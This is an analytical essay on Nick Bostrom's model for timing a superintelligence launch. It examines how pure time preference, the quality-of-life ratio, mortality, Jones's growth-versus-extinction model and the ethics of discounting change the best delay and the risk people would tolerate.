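Without discounting, the best delay is almost the same whether life after the transition would be equally good or ten times better. The long life is already worth so much more than the short one that improving its quality changes little. At a 5% discount rate, the same difference in quality changes the best delay by ten years.

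Discounting also changes the risk that people should accept. With a Q of 10, someone who doesn't discount should launch when the risk has fallen to 19%, while someone who discounts at 3% should launch at 32%, and someone who discounts at 5% should launch at 39%. So among people who expect a much better life, someone who discounts at 5% should accept about twice as high a chance of killing everyone as someone who doesn't discount.

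Choosing the right date also matters more when Q is higher. Someone who discounts at 3% but launches on the date that is best without discounting loses only about 0.1 discounted years of life at her present quality when Q is 1, half a year when Q is 2, and 12.6 years when Q is 10. If nobody ever launched, her whole present life would be worth only 18.2 of these years.

These figures assume that twice as many QALYs are exactly twice as good. Many people would disagree, since they would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom therefore also tries a version in which extra QALYs matter less the more a person already has. His medium setting, based on studies of how people value longer lives, counts a doubling of QALYs as an improvement of about 67% rather than 100%. With a Q of 2 and a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the best delay in the example from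 6.7 to 8.4 years. Discounting still brings the launch forward by about three years, since the same calculation without it gives a delay of about 11.5 years.

### When safety improves slowly

A Q of 2 is well above the critical value when risk falls by 10% a year, but below it when risk falls by 1% a year. So with an initial risk of 80%, discounting shortens some delays and lengthens others, even though life after the transition is twice as good in every case.

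| Yearly fall in risk (Q = 2) | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | never | never |
| 0.1% | launch now | 20 years | 122 years | 203 years |
| 1% | 13 years | 22 years | 27 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 13.7 years | 12.2 years | 11.1 years | 10.1 years |
| 50% | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |

The three discounted columns are Bostrom's own results, and the first column follows from his formula. In the row for 1% progress, a 3% discount rate roughly doubles the delay, from 13 years to 27. In the row for 0.1%, someone who doesn't discount should launch immediately, because her threshold is 95%, while someone who discounts at 5% should wait two centuries.

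His statement that discounting hastens the launch when the quality gap is large enough is therefore correct, but how large the gap must be depends on how fast safety is improving. Someone who expects a Q of 2 needs to know that rate to tell whether discounting gives her a reason to hurry or to wait.

In the first row, safety never improves, so r is zero and no finite Q satisfies the condition. A higher discount rate then always makes people more cautious, however good the future might be. With a Q of 2, for example, the highest tolerable risk falls from 98.6% without discounting to 72% at a 3% discount rate and 66% at 5%. Discounting can penalise waiting only for people who would otherwise have a reason to wait. Here they have none, because they gain nothing by launching later rather than now. Their only real choice is between launching now and never launching.

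### Why people may disagree

Q is a ratio, so it depends on how good a person's life is now as well as on how good it could become. Someone who is poor or in constant pain may expect a Q of 10 from a transition that would give a rich and healthy person only 1.1. If safety improves by 10% a year, the critical value of Q is 1.23 for anyone with an average life expectancy. Even if these two people agreed about the risk, the rate of progress and a discount rate of 3%, discounting would give the poor or suffering person a reason to launch sooner and the rich and healthy person a reason to launch later.

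Perhaps surprisingly, the critical Q is higher for older people. With 10% progress, it is 1.9 for an elderly person with a constant 10% yearly chance of dying, who can expect ten more years on average, and only 1.15 for someone who can expect 60 more. The elderly person has such a strong reason to hurry that she would accept a 48% risk even if Q were 1 and she didn't discount. A launch that dangerous makes the near future worse unless life afterwards is almost twice as good, so for smaller improvements discounting makes her less willing to launch.

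Bostrom lists people with higher discount rates, the old, the sick and the poor among those who should prefer an earlier launch. But for people with high discount rates, this is true only if their Q is above the critical value. An older or sicker person should accept a higher risk whatever her discount rate, because a higher m0 always raises P*.

### Why a far better future changes little more

In the model, even if life after the transition were a million times better than life now, that wouldn't justify accepting almost any risk to launch immediately, as long as people can wait for the launch to become safer.

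As Q grows, the term (m1 + ρ)/Q in the threshold shrinks to nothing. P* therefore approaches an upper limit:

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

If risk falls by 10% a year, this limit is 19% without discounting, 34% at a 3% discount rate and 42% at 5%. No improvement in quality, however large, can justify launching at a risk above the limit.

To see why, imagine that the later life is so good that the present one counts for nothing in comparison. All that matters is getting there, and getting there soon. A launch after t years succeeds with probability 1 − P, and to benefit from it a person must first survive the wait. She should therefore choose the date that maximises

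e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − P)

This is the tree problem again. The chance of a successful launch takes the place of the timber's value, and the yearly chance of dying takes the place of fire. She should wait while the chance of success is growing faster than m0 + ρ, and launch when its growth has slowed to that rate:

rP/(1 − P) = m0 + ρ

Solving this for P gives the upper limit. It also shows why a higher discount rate always favours haste when Q is very large. Like the owner of a growing tree, a person with a very large Q gets almost nothing from the years of waiting compared with life afterwards.

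Most of the effect of quality comes from quite small improvements. As Q rises from 1 to infinity, the threshold rises by a fixed total amount, and a fraction 1 − 1/Q of that rise has happened by any given Q. This fraction is half when Q is 2, nine-tenths when Q is 10 and 99.9% when Q is 1,000. In the 50% example with a 3% discount rate, the best delay falls from 11.3 years when Q is 1 to 6.7 when Q is 2, 4.1 when Q is 10 and 3.6 when Q is 1,000. Larger values make almost no difference.

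So people who agree life would be at least ten times better don't need to settle whether it would be ten or ten thousand times better. But the difference between slightly better and twice as good matters a great deal.

Slow safety progress makes quality more important. These are Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 80% and a 3% discount rate:

| Yearly fall in risk | Q = 1 | Q = 2 | Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
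| None | never | never | launch now |
| 0.1% | 612 years | 122 years | launch now |
| 1% | 76 years | 27 years | 2.6 months |
| 10% | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

If life afterwards will be better, people will accept more risk and so wait less. When risk falls by half or more each year, this shortens the wait by only months, because risk soon becomes low anyway. When risk falls by 1% a year, even a small fall takes many years, so accepting modestly more risk shortens the wait by decades.

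### If people had already stopped ageing

So far, a successful transition has brought both a longer life and a better one. To see what discounting does to the better life alone, suppose that ordinary medicine has already lowered everyone's yearly chance of dying to 1 in 1,400, the rate that the model assumes after success. The technology can then offer only higher quality. Since m0 equals m1, the threshold becomes

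P* = (m1 + ρ)(1 − 1/Q)/(m1 + ρ + r)

and the critical value of Q is exactly 1. Any improvement in quality, however small, is now enough to make discounting favour an earlier launch. In the original model, discounting could favour waiting even when Q was above 1, but only because the launch also promised to save people from a high death rate.

Waiting now does almost no harm to someone who doesn't discount. She is very unlikely to die while waiting, and she loses little by starting a 1,400-year life some decades late. With a Q of 2 and risk falling by 10% a year, she should accept a risk of only 0.3%, compared with 11% at a 3% discount rate. The table compares the best delays when the initial risk is 50%.

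| Pure time preference (Q = 2) | Tolerable risk, low mortality | Best delay, low mortality | Best delay, usual mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 47 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 6.5% | 19 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11% | 14 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 16% | 11 years | 5.7 years |

A 3% discount rate shortens the delay by two and a half years at the usual death rate and by 33 years at the low one. If people stopped dying altogether and the launch kept becoming safer, someone who didn't discount would never have a reason to stop waiting, but someone who discounted at 3% would still launch once the risk fell to 11%. Bostrom argues in general terms that even without deaths, people might launch fairly soon if they discount, expect a better life afterwards and see safety improving at a reasonable rate.

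He also tested low mortality in a more detailed model, in which the rate of safety progress changes. Once the technology exists, researchers can study the real system, so risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% for a year. After that, progress slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%. The model assumes a Q of 2 and gives extra QALYs diminishing weight. These are his best delays when the technology is available immediately and the five-year stage brings 5% progress a year:

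| Initial risk | Usual mortality, 3% discount rate | Low mortality, 3% | Low mortality, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

The waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows at those points, which makes them natural times to stop waiting. Bostrom ran eight versions of this model at seven levels of initial risk, with different waits before the technology becomes available and different rates of progress. In all 56 combinations with low mortality, people who discount at 3% should launch no later than those who discount at 1.5%. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on a constant rate of safety progress.

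Expecting low mortality could affect the decision before mortality falls. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because their chance of dying during that time would be no greater than in ten years at present. But this comparison counts only deaths, and at a 3% discount rate a 50-year delay also removes 78% of the value of the better life after launch. Suppose mortality is already at its low level, Q is 2 and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year. Someone who discounts at 3% would lose about nine discounted years by launching after 50 years instead of 14. Waiting 50 years would be worthwhile only for people who barely discount or who expect little improvement in quality.

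### How likely is longevity medicine?

Some LessWrong readers complained that the paper puts no probability on this kind of medicine. One of them, DaystarEld, argued that the paper's main results therefore assume the chance is close to zero. Yet Bostrom admits that such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably.

Another reader replied, correctly, that the paper does model the case and shows that it lengthens the delay. But this doesn't answer the objection, because deciding when to launch requires combining the results for high and low mortality, and that takes some idea of how likely each is.

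How much the missing probability matters depends on the discount rate. In the example with a Q of 2 and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay at a 3% discount rate is 6.7 years if mortality stays at its usual level and 14 years if it drops to the low level at once. If mortality drops later, or only might drop, the best delay is between the two, so the probability only affects whether to keep waiting between years 6.7 and 14. Without discounting, the range is 9.2 to 47 years. DaystarEld's objection is therefore much more serious for people who discount the future less.

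The range would be wider if the new medicine also improved life before the transition, as a treatment that kept people young almost certainly would. Superintelligence would then improve life by less. If Q fell from 2 to 1.2 and mortality was low, the best delay at a 3% discount rate would be 25 years rather than 14.

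## How much better the future could be

If safety improves by 10% a year, discounting favours an earlier launch only when life afterwards would be more than 1.23 times as good as life now. A technology that might cure every disease and make everyone rich could still fall short of that, because Q compares whole years of life, and most people value simply being alive so highly that even enormous wealth might not make a year 23% better.

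### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year people run it, but each of those years carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He admits he made up the risk figures. People choose how long to run the AI, and if they survive, they consume the higher amount forever.

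Whether to run the AI for another year depends on how much consumption a year of life is worth. Jones starts from a typical American estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes. Another year of running the AI gives people 10% more consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times their consumption, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile, and remains so until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times what they consume.

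How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When η is 1 (log utility), each 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to welfare however rich people already are. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and they have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should never begin.

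Jones's second model is a single choice between ordinary growth of 2% a year and an AI that raises growth to 10% but might kill everyone on the day people adopt it. He also tries a version in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and one in which the AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. These are the highest risks of extinction that people should accept:

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
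|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η at 2 or more, even infinite consumption isn't worth a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they are "in the same units" as the lives that people would be gambling, and extra years don't lose their worth in the way that extra consumption does. (Jones simply adds up years of life. Someone for whom later years matter less would accept less risk.)

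In Jones's model, as in Bostrom's, a higher discount rate leads people to accept more risk when AI only makes them richer, but less when it also lengthens their lives. Jones includes people born later, so he subtracts the birth rate from pure time preference, and he tries cutting the resulting rate from 1% to −0.45%. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, this cut lowers the tolerable risk from 7% to 3% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. A higher rate raises the tolerable risk when AI only makes people richer because ordinary growth would eventually have made them rich anyway, so AI's advantage is largest in the early years.

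### The most that wealth can add

Jones's figures are enough to calculate Q. Measure consumption, c, in multiples of today's American average, and count being dead as zero. If a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, the welfare of a year is

6 + ln c, if η is 1

6 + (1 − c^(1−η))/(η − 1), if η is above 1

Both formulas give 6 at today's consumption, so Q is the result at the new consumption level divided by 6. Under log utility, raising consumption tenfold adds 2.3, so Q is 8.3/6, or 1.38.

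| Rise in consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Tenfold | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Hundredfold | 1.77 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

When η is above 1, wealth cannot raise Q above 1 + 1/(6(η − 1)). For an η of 2, this ceiling is 1.17, which is below the critical value of 1.23. If η is more than about 1.7, no amount of wealth can raise Q to the critical value. Under log utility, a fourfold rise in consumption would be enough to reach it, but reaching the Q of 2 in Bostrom's main examples would take a 400-fold rise.

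If a successful transition made the average American rich and nearly immortal but changed nothing else, a 3% discount rate might well be a reason for her to wait. I would not rely heavily on this conclusion, though.

At the current worldwide death rate, the critical value is only 1.07, and a tenfold rise in consumption is enough to exceed it even if η is 3. But if safety improves by only 1% a year, the critical value is 3.4, and consumption would have to rise about two-million-fold to reach it, even under log utility.

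Ordinary growth further limits how much better a transition could make life. At 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years without any transition. With η at 2, unlimited wealth would then make a year of life only 1.08 times as good as it would be without the transition.

### Health, work and habit

Bostrom hopes mostly for benefits other than consumption, such as medicine that regrows lost neurons and restores the old to youthful vigour, which no amount of money can buy today. His values of 2 and 10 for Q are illustrations and aren't derived from these hopes.

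One way to measure the value of better health is to ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up for it. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. For these patients, a month in excellent health is worth at most 12/11 of a month in their present state, so restoring their health gives a Q of no more than about 1.09.

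That is surprisingly low for people old and ill enough to be in hospital. The people who would have made medical decisions for them expected them to give up more time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. They may have got used to poor health, though some may have recovered.

Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people value longer lives, and it does support that. But it also counts against a large Q, because people who already value their lives highly can't gain much proportionally from better ones. However, the patients were considering good health for a few remaining months. They might value being young again, among friends who were young again too, far more.

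Several modest gains can still add up. If wealth gives a Q of 1.15, health gives 1.09 and the two multiply, the total is 1.25, just above the critical value. Freedom from work could matter about as much. Suppose someone works 40 of her 112 waking hours each week and finds an hour of work half as good as a free hour. Never having to work again would then make her life 1.22 times as good. (Someone who loves her job would gain nothing from this and might lose by it.)

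People may also get used to better circumstances, which can stop discounting from shortening the best delay. Suppose a launch would at first make life twice as good, but the improvement would then shrink toward a lasting 10%, with the gap halving every three and a half years. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then 9.3 years without discounting and 9.4 years with a 3% discount rate. If life stayed twice as good, the same discounting would shorten the best delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years.

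### Risking a whole life at once

Lung cancer patients sometimes face a choice much like the heart patient's. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer who could have radiation instead of surgery. Surgery may offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy, but the patient might die in the operation. They measured how much each patient valued different lengths of life and combined the answers with survival data for both treatments. The patients were so averse to the risk of immediate death that radiation appeared to be the better choice for several of them.

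Answers to such questions depend on how researchers ask them. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) describes a later experiment in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between the same two treatments. Some saw the results as chances of living, and others saw the same results as chances of dying.

The parameter η concerns extra consumption within a year and so affects how good that year is. It has nothing to do with the patients' reluctance. Someone can also care less about extra years when she already expects many, and this affects how large a gamble she will take with her whole life, even if Q stays the same.

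Bostrom models this second kind of curvature with the function

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is a person's total discounted QALYs, including those she has while waiting for the launch. If γ is zero, extra QALYs keep their full worth. He sets γ at 0.15, 0.26 or 0.35, and 0.26 is the medium setting mentioned earlier.

Curvature over a lifetime always lengthens the delay in these examples. With a Q of 2, a 3% discount rate and a 50% risk, Bostrom's lowest setting adds one year to the best delay and his highest adds 2.3 years. But curvature also changes what discounting does:

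| Q | γ = 0, no discounting | γ = 0, 3% | γ = 0.26, no discounting | γ = 0.26, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.23 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 8.4 |

When γ is 0.26, a 3% discount rate shortens the delay even at a Q of 1.23, where it previously had no effect. The break-even value of Q falls to about 1.1, so tenfold wealth with an η of 2, which gives a Q of 1.15, would now be enough for discounting to shorten the delay. The break-even value falls because lifetime curvature, although a reason to wait, adds most to the delay of someone who doesn't discount. Failure would leave her with about ten years of life and success with about a thousand. For someone who discounts at 3%, the gap is smaller, between about nine and 25 discounted years when Q is 1.

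In studies of how people value longer lives, impatience can produce nearly the same answers as a positive γ. Someone with a γ of 0.26 who doesn't discount values 22 years of life about 7.3% more than 20 years, while someone with a γ of zero who discounts at 3% values it about 7.1% more. If the studies used to estimate γ didn't separate the two, a model with both a 3% discount rate and a γ of 0.26 counts the same impatience twice. Bostrom doesn't discuss this. If impatience explains all the curvature, the best delay with a Q of 2 is 6.7 years, not 8.4.

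Bostrom also tries an exponential function in place of the power function and finds broadly similar delays. But the exponential function can lead to much more caution when the discount rate is low and Q is large, because it makes aversion to risk rise with the size of the potential gain.

### Failures worse than death

So far, this report has assumed that a failed launch is worth zero because everyone dies. But a failure might leave people alive in lasting misery or servitude, which many would consider worse than death.

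Let C be the value of a successful launch on the day it happens, and suppose that a failure is worth −L instead of zero. If the risk is P, launching is worth

(1 − P)C − PL = C − P(C + L) = C × [1 − P(C + L)/C]

This is exactly what the launch would be worth if failure simply killed everyone but the risk were P(C + L)/C. The patient can therefore solve the old problem with this larger risk, which falls at the same yearly rate as the true one. She should launch when the larger risk reaches the old threshold P*, which happens when the true risk reaches

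P* × C/(C + L)

With a Q of 2, a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold P* is 24.7% and C is 65.1 discounted years. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, L is also 65.1, and the threshold halves to 12.4%. The risk takes 6.6 years to halve, so if it starts at 50%, the best delay grows from 6.7 to 13.3 years.

If only one failure in ten would be that bad and the rest would kill everyone, the average L is 6.5. The threshold is then 22.5%, and the extra wait is about 11 months. If every failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the threshold falls to 2.2% and the extra wait is almost 23 years.

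The effect of discounting then depends on how long the misery would last. If it would last as long as the good life after a success, discounting shrinks C and L by the same factor, so C/(C + L) and the critical value of Q don't change. If the misery would be intense but brief, discounting shrinks C much more than L. A higher discount rate then lowers C/(C + L), which gives an impatient person an extra reason to wait.

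Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If so, people could tolerate a higher risk of misalignment than his figures suggest.

### Whose impatience favours an early launch

The wealth calculation used an average American, but poorer people would gain more. If a successful transition gave everyone ten times the consumption of the average American today, then under log utility Q would be 1.8 for someone who now lives on $10,000 a year and 1.12 for someone who lives on $160,000. With η at 2, the gap widens, and the values of Q are 2.3 and 1.02. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards.

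His formula gives implausible results for the very poor. With η at 2, it implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and many people who live on less would surely disagree.

Age matters as well as wealth. The table compares three people who face a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The first two have the Qs just given for log utility, and the third has the Q of 1.25 from combining wealth and health.

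| Person | Average years left | Q | Critical Q | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor worker | 30 | 1.8 | 1.31 | 7.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Rich and middle-aged | 40 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 9.3 years | 10.1 years |
| Comfortable and elderly | 10 | 1.25 | 1.94 | 4 months | 1 year |

The poor worker and the elderly person should both want an earlier launch than the rich middle-aged person, but only the poor worker's impatience is a reason to hurry. The elderly person's impatience would also be a reason to hurry if the transition made her life more than about twice as good, as a return to youth might.

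A single launch date can't suit all three, so someone has to decide whose interests count most. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

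It is less obvious whether old people are worse off than young ones, since they have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to give them lower priority because of the years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just for having lived less. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 probably have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from future medicine and the very oldest have already outlived most others. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour an earlier launch there, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many children die young.

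The opposite conclusion follows if a full life lasts about 70 years and further years add little. Young people then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and a success is worth less because much of its value lies in extra centuries of life. Bostrom rejects this view, which he suspects seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful transition might remove.

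Many people also care about people of other ages. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

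## Whether welfare should be discounted at all

In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate shortens the patient's best delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years if the operation doubles her quality of life. If it only gives her more years, the same rate extends the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Both changes come entirely from pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life because it comes later. If that preference is a mistake, she would be wrong to change the delay in either case. Without it, the only downside of waiting is that she might die first and miss the years the operation would have given her.

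Bostrom writes that decision-makers are "sometimes supposed to" have a pure time preference and works out what follows if they do, but he doesn't argue that they should. Whether they should is an old dispute. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys both sides.

### The case against discounting welfare

A headache is bad because of how it feels to the person who has it, and that doesn't depend on when it happens. If two headaches hurt equally and the people who have them are alike in every way that matters, preventing one is worth as much as preventing the other, whichever comes first. A positive discount rate on welfare (ρ) is inconsistent with this because it gives the later headache less weight.

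The 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which a person lives makes no difference to the value of his happiness. Ramsey agreed, although his rule includes ρ. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) calls discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and attributes it to a weak imagination. Both men were close to utilitarianism, but John Rawls, its most prominent critic in the 20th century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference, as Mogensen (2022) points out in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*

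Someone could accept all this and still say that later benefits usually matter less for some other reason. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considered the usual reasons and argued that people should count each one directly, because none of them grows by a steady percentage every year. He repeated the argument in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), written with the economist Tyler Cowen.

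Uncertainty, one possible reason for discounting welfare, can justify expecting fewer future deaths, but the deaths that do occur would be just as bad. For example, people might reasonably think that a radiation leak in 400 years would kill far fewer people because medicine will have found a remedy by then. Discounting welfare at 5% a year would also make each of those deaths count for far less. Parfit wrote that, at this rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, though the correct figure is nearer 300 million.

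Another proposed reason for discounting is that people can reinvest early benefits. This is true of money, but if an airport would destroy beautiful countryside, people can't invest next year's enjoyment of it to get more enjoyment later. Parfit also imagined a policy that might cause genetic deformities, for which the government would pay each victim a fixed sum. The government could set aside less money now for a victim in twenty years than for a victim next year, because it could invest the money in the meantime. But if the government isn't going to pay, the later deformity is no less bad, and an analyst who has built reinvestment into a discount rate may overlook this.

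People also discount because they expect later generations to be richer, but Parfit pointed out that some of them may not be.

The timing model already accounts for uncertainty and greater wealth through its hazard rates, initial risk and quality ratio, and people can't invest a year of health to earn a return. Parfit's argument therefore leaves no reason to discount welfare at rate ρ in this model.

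Greaves also gives an argument from Cowen that uses the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. By this principle, it is better if she lives later. But a planner who discounts welfare at 3% a year would prefer her to live a century earlier unless the later life were about 20 times as good.

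The other argument, for which Greaves also refers to the philosopher John Broome, concerns how a discounter should treat the past. If she applies the same formula backwards at 3%, a death a century ago was 20 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If she discounts only the future, she can foresee regretting her own choices. Greaves imagines a man, Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he weights both days equally and wishes he had chosen the two. Greaves thinks this is less serious than a plan Ben would try to reverse before carrying it out, since he never has to stop his later self from changing the plan, but it is still awkward that he can foresee the regret on Monday.

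### How much would zero discounting demand?

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known reply. He assumed that each generation knows it has a duty to treat all generations equally but doesn't feel compelled to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. He calculated that, under plausible conditions, zero pure time preference would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations.

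A simple economy shows where a figure like this comes from. Suppose capital earns a constant return R and is the only source of income. By the Ramsey rule, people should save until R equals ρ + η × g, so consumption should grow at (R − ρ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and this requires people to save a fraction g/R of their income:

share of income saved = (1 − ρ/R)/η

If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero, the optimal share of income to save is 1/η, where η is the elasticity of marginal utility. That share is two-thirds when η is 1.5. With a 6% return, raising ρ to 1.5% lowers the share to a half, and raising it to 3% lowers the share to a third. Saving two-thirds seems especially unreasonable because the people who benefit will be richer than the people who save.

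However, an η of 3 also lowers the share to a third, even without any impatience. Technical progress lowers it too, since it will make later people better off whatever the present generation saves. Parfit's answer was that if no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, people should simply say so instead of discounting. Suppose the same sacrifice could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later. A discount rate could still lead people to prevent the small one.

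I don't think Arrow's argument supports a positive rate in Bostrom's problem, though it has more force if future generations count. Bostrom includes only people alive now, and the same people wait and benefit. Without discounting, the patient should often wait longer, but she does so for her own sake. Old people may have a complaint, because the best date for the average person is too late for them. But discounting wouldn't reliably help them, since it makes the wait even longer when Q is below the critical value.

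### Infinite futures

Adding up welfare without discounting also fails when the future is infinite. One unit of welfare every year and two units every year both add up to infinity, so the totals don't show that the second future is better. Tjalling Koopmans (1960) and Peter Diamond (1965) showed that no complete ranking of infinite futures, by addition or any other method, can treat all generations equally, always favour improvements, and satisfy a standard continuity condition, which roughly means that very small changes in welfare never change the ranking abruptly. Some economists take this as a reason to discount. Others reject the continuity condition, because a complete and impartial ranking is possible without it.

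The timing model has a similar problem if nobody ever dies and the launch keeps getting safer, because someone who doesn't discount then has no best launch date.

Any positive discount rate solves this. But the economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that the rate can be as small as anyone likes, and Greaves gives the example of 10^(−100)% a year. With a Q of 2 and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, that rate produces a best launch date about 2,200 years from now. With a discount rate of 3%, the best date is 14 years away. So the results of Koopmans and Diamond might justify discounting a little, but they don't justify a rate of 3%. The problem doesn't come up in Bostrom's main model, because people's expected lifespans are finite.

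### Caring more about people who are closer

Mogensen defends discounting on the grounds that people may care more about some people than about others. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people might care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and less about each generation after that. He calls this discounting for kinship.

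Parfit had considered this idea and thought it could justify very little. He doubted that anyone should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth, so he thought the discounting should level off. He also thought that family and national ties don't matter when the effect is a grave harm. For example, if a government's nuclear tests would kill several people, it shouldn't move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. Broome repeated Parfit's remarks with approval in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992).

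Mogensen replies that special ties do affect the morality of grave harms. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that one person is your child. He admits that most future people will not be descendants of any given person alive today, so kinship gives that person no reason to care about some of these strangers more than others. But he argues that this matters much less for decisions humanity makes as a whole, such as climate policy, because everyone alive today can share reasons to favour the generations closest to them.

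A launch is also a decision for humanity as a whole, but kinship still gives no reason to discount welfare in Bostrom's model. A mother who favours her daughter over strangers gives extra weight to every year of her daughter's life, including the most distant. Among people who are already alive, such partiality is a reason to care more about some people than others, but not to care more about anyone's earlier years than her later ones.

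### May a person discount her own future?

The patient is comparing years of her own life rather than the lives of different people, so it is more plausible that she may weigh those years however she likes.

Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) defends discounting within a life using preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they want. Someone may care more about the Knicks, a New York basketball team, in 2022 than in 2030. That preference may be irrational, but caring about the Knicks at all is no easier to defend, and a preference utilitarian counts the preference anyway. This defence fails between generations, because no one person's preference about how to divide welfare between her own years and someone else's could settle the matter for both of them.

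Another defence is, roughly, that it is rational for a person to care less about her distant future because her connection with her later self fades. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification of discounting. Philosophers distinguish psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, from psychological continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of such links. For example, an old woman who remembers nothing of her childhood is still continuous with the child she was if she remembers being forty and, at forty, remembered her childhood. Ahmed argues that the standard version of the defence treats both relations as reasons for a person to care about her future, and so supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. They could offer her a series of trades that she would accept but that together are sure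 to leave her worse off.

Even if the defence works, a discount based on years is the wrong kind for a transition, because the number of years that have passed is only a rough guide to how much the connection has faded. A transition that profoundly changed the patient's mind could weaken the connection in a day. If she cares only half as much about the person she would become, success is worth half as much to her whenever it happens. A Q of 2 then counts as a Q of 1, and at a 3% discount rate her best delay in the 50% example rises from 6.7 to 11.3 years. Her worry about changing is therefore a reason to wait, even though ordinary impatience is a reason to hurry when Q is 2.

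### Choosing one rate for everybody

Bostrom compares the transition to a patient's decision that depends partly on her own discount rate. He then applies a single rate to a decision made for the whole current population, without explaining what justifies this step. Showing that a person may discount her own future isn't enough to justify it, because the planner is discounting other people's futures.

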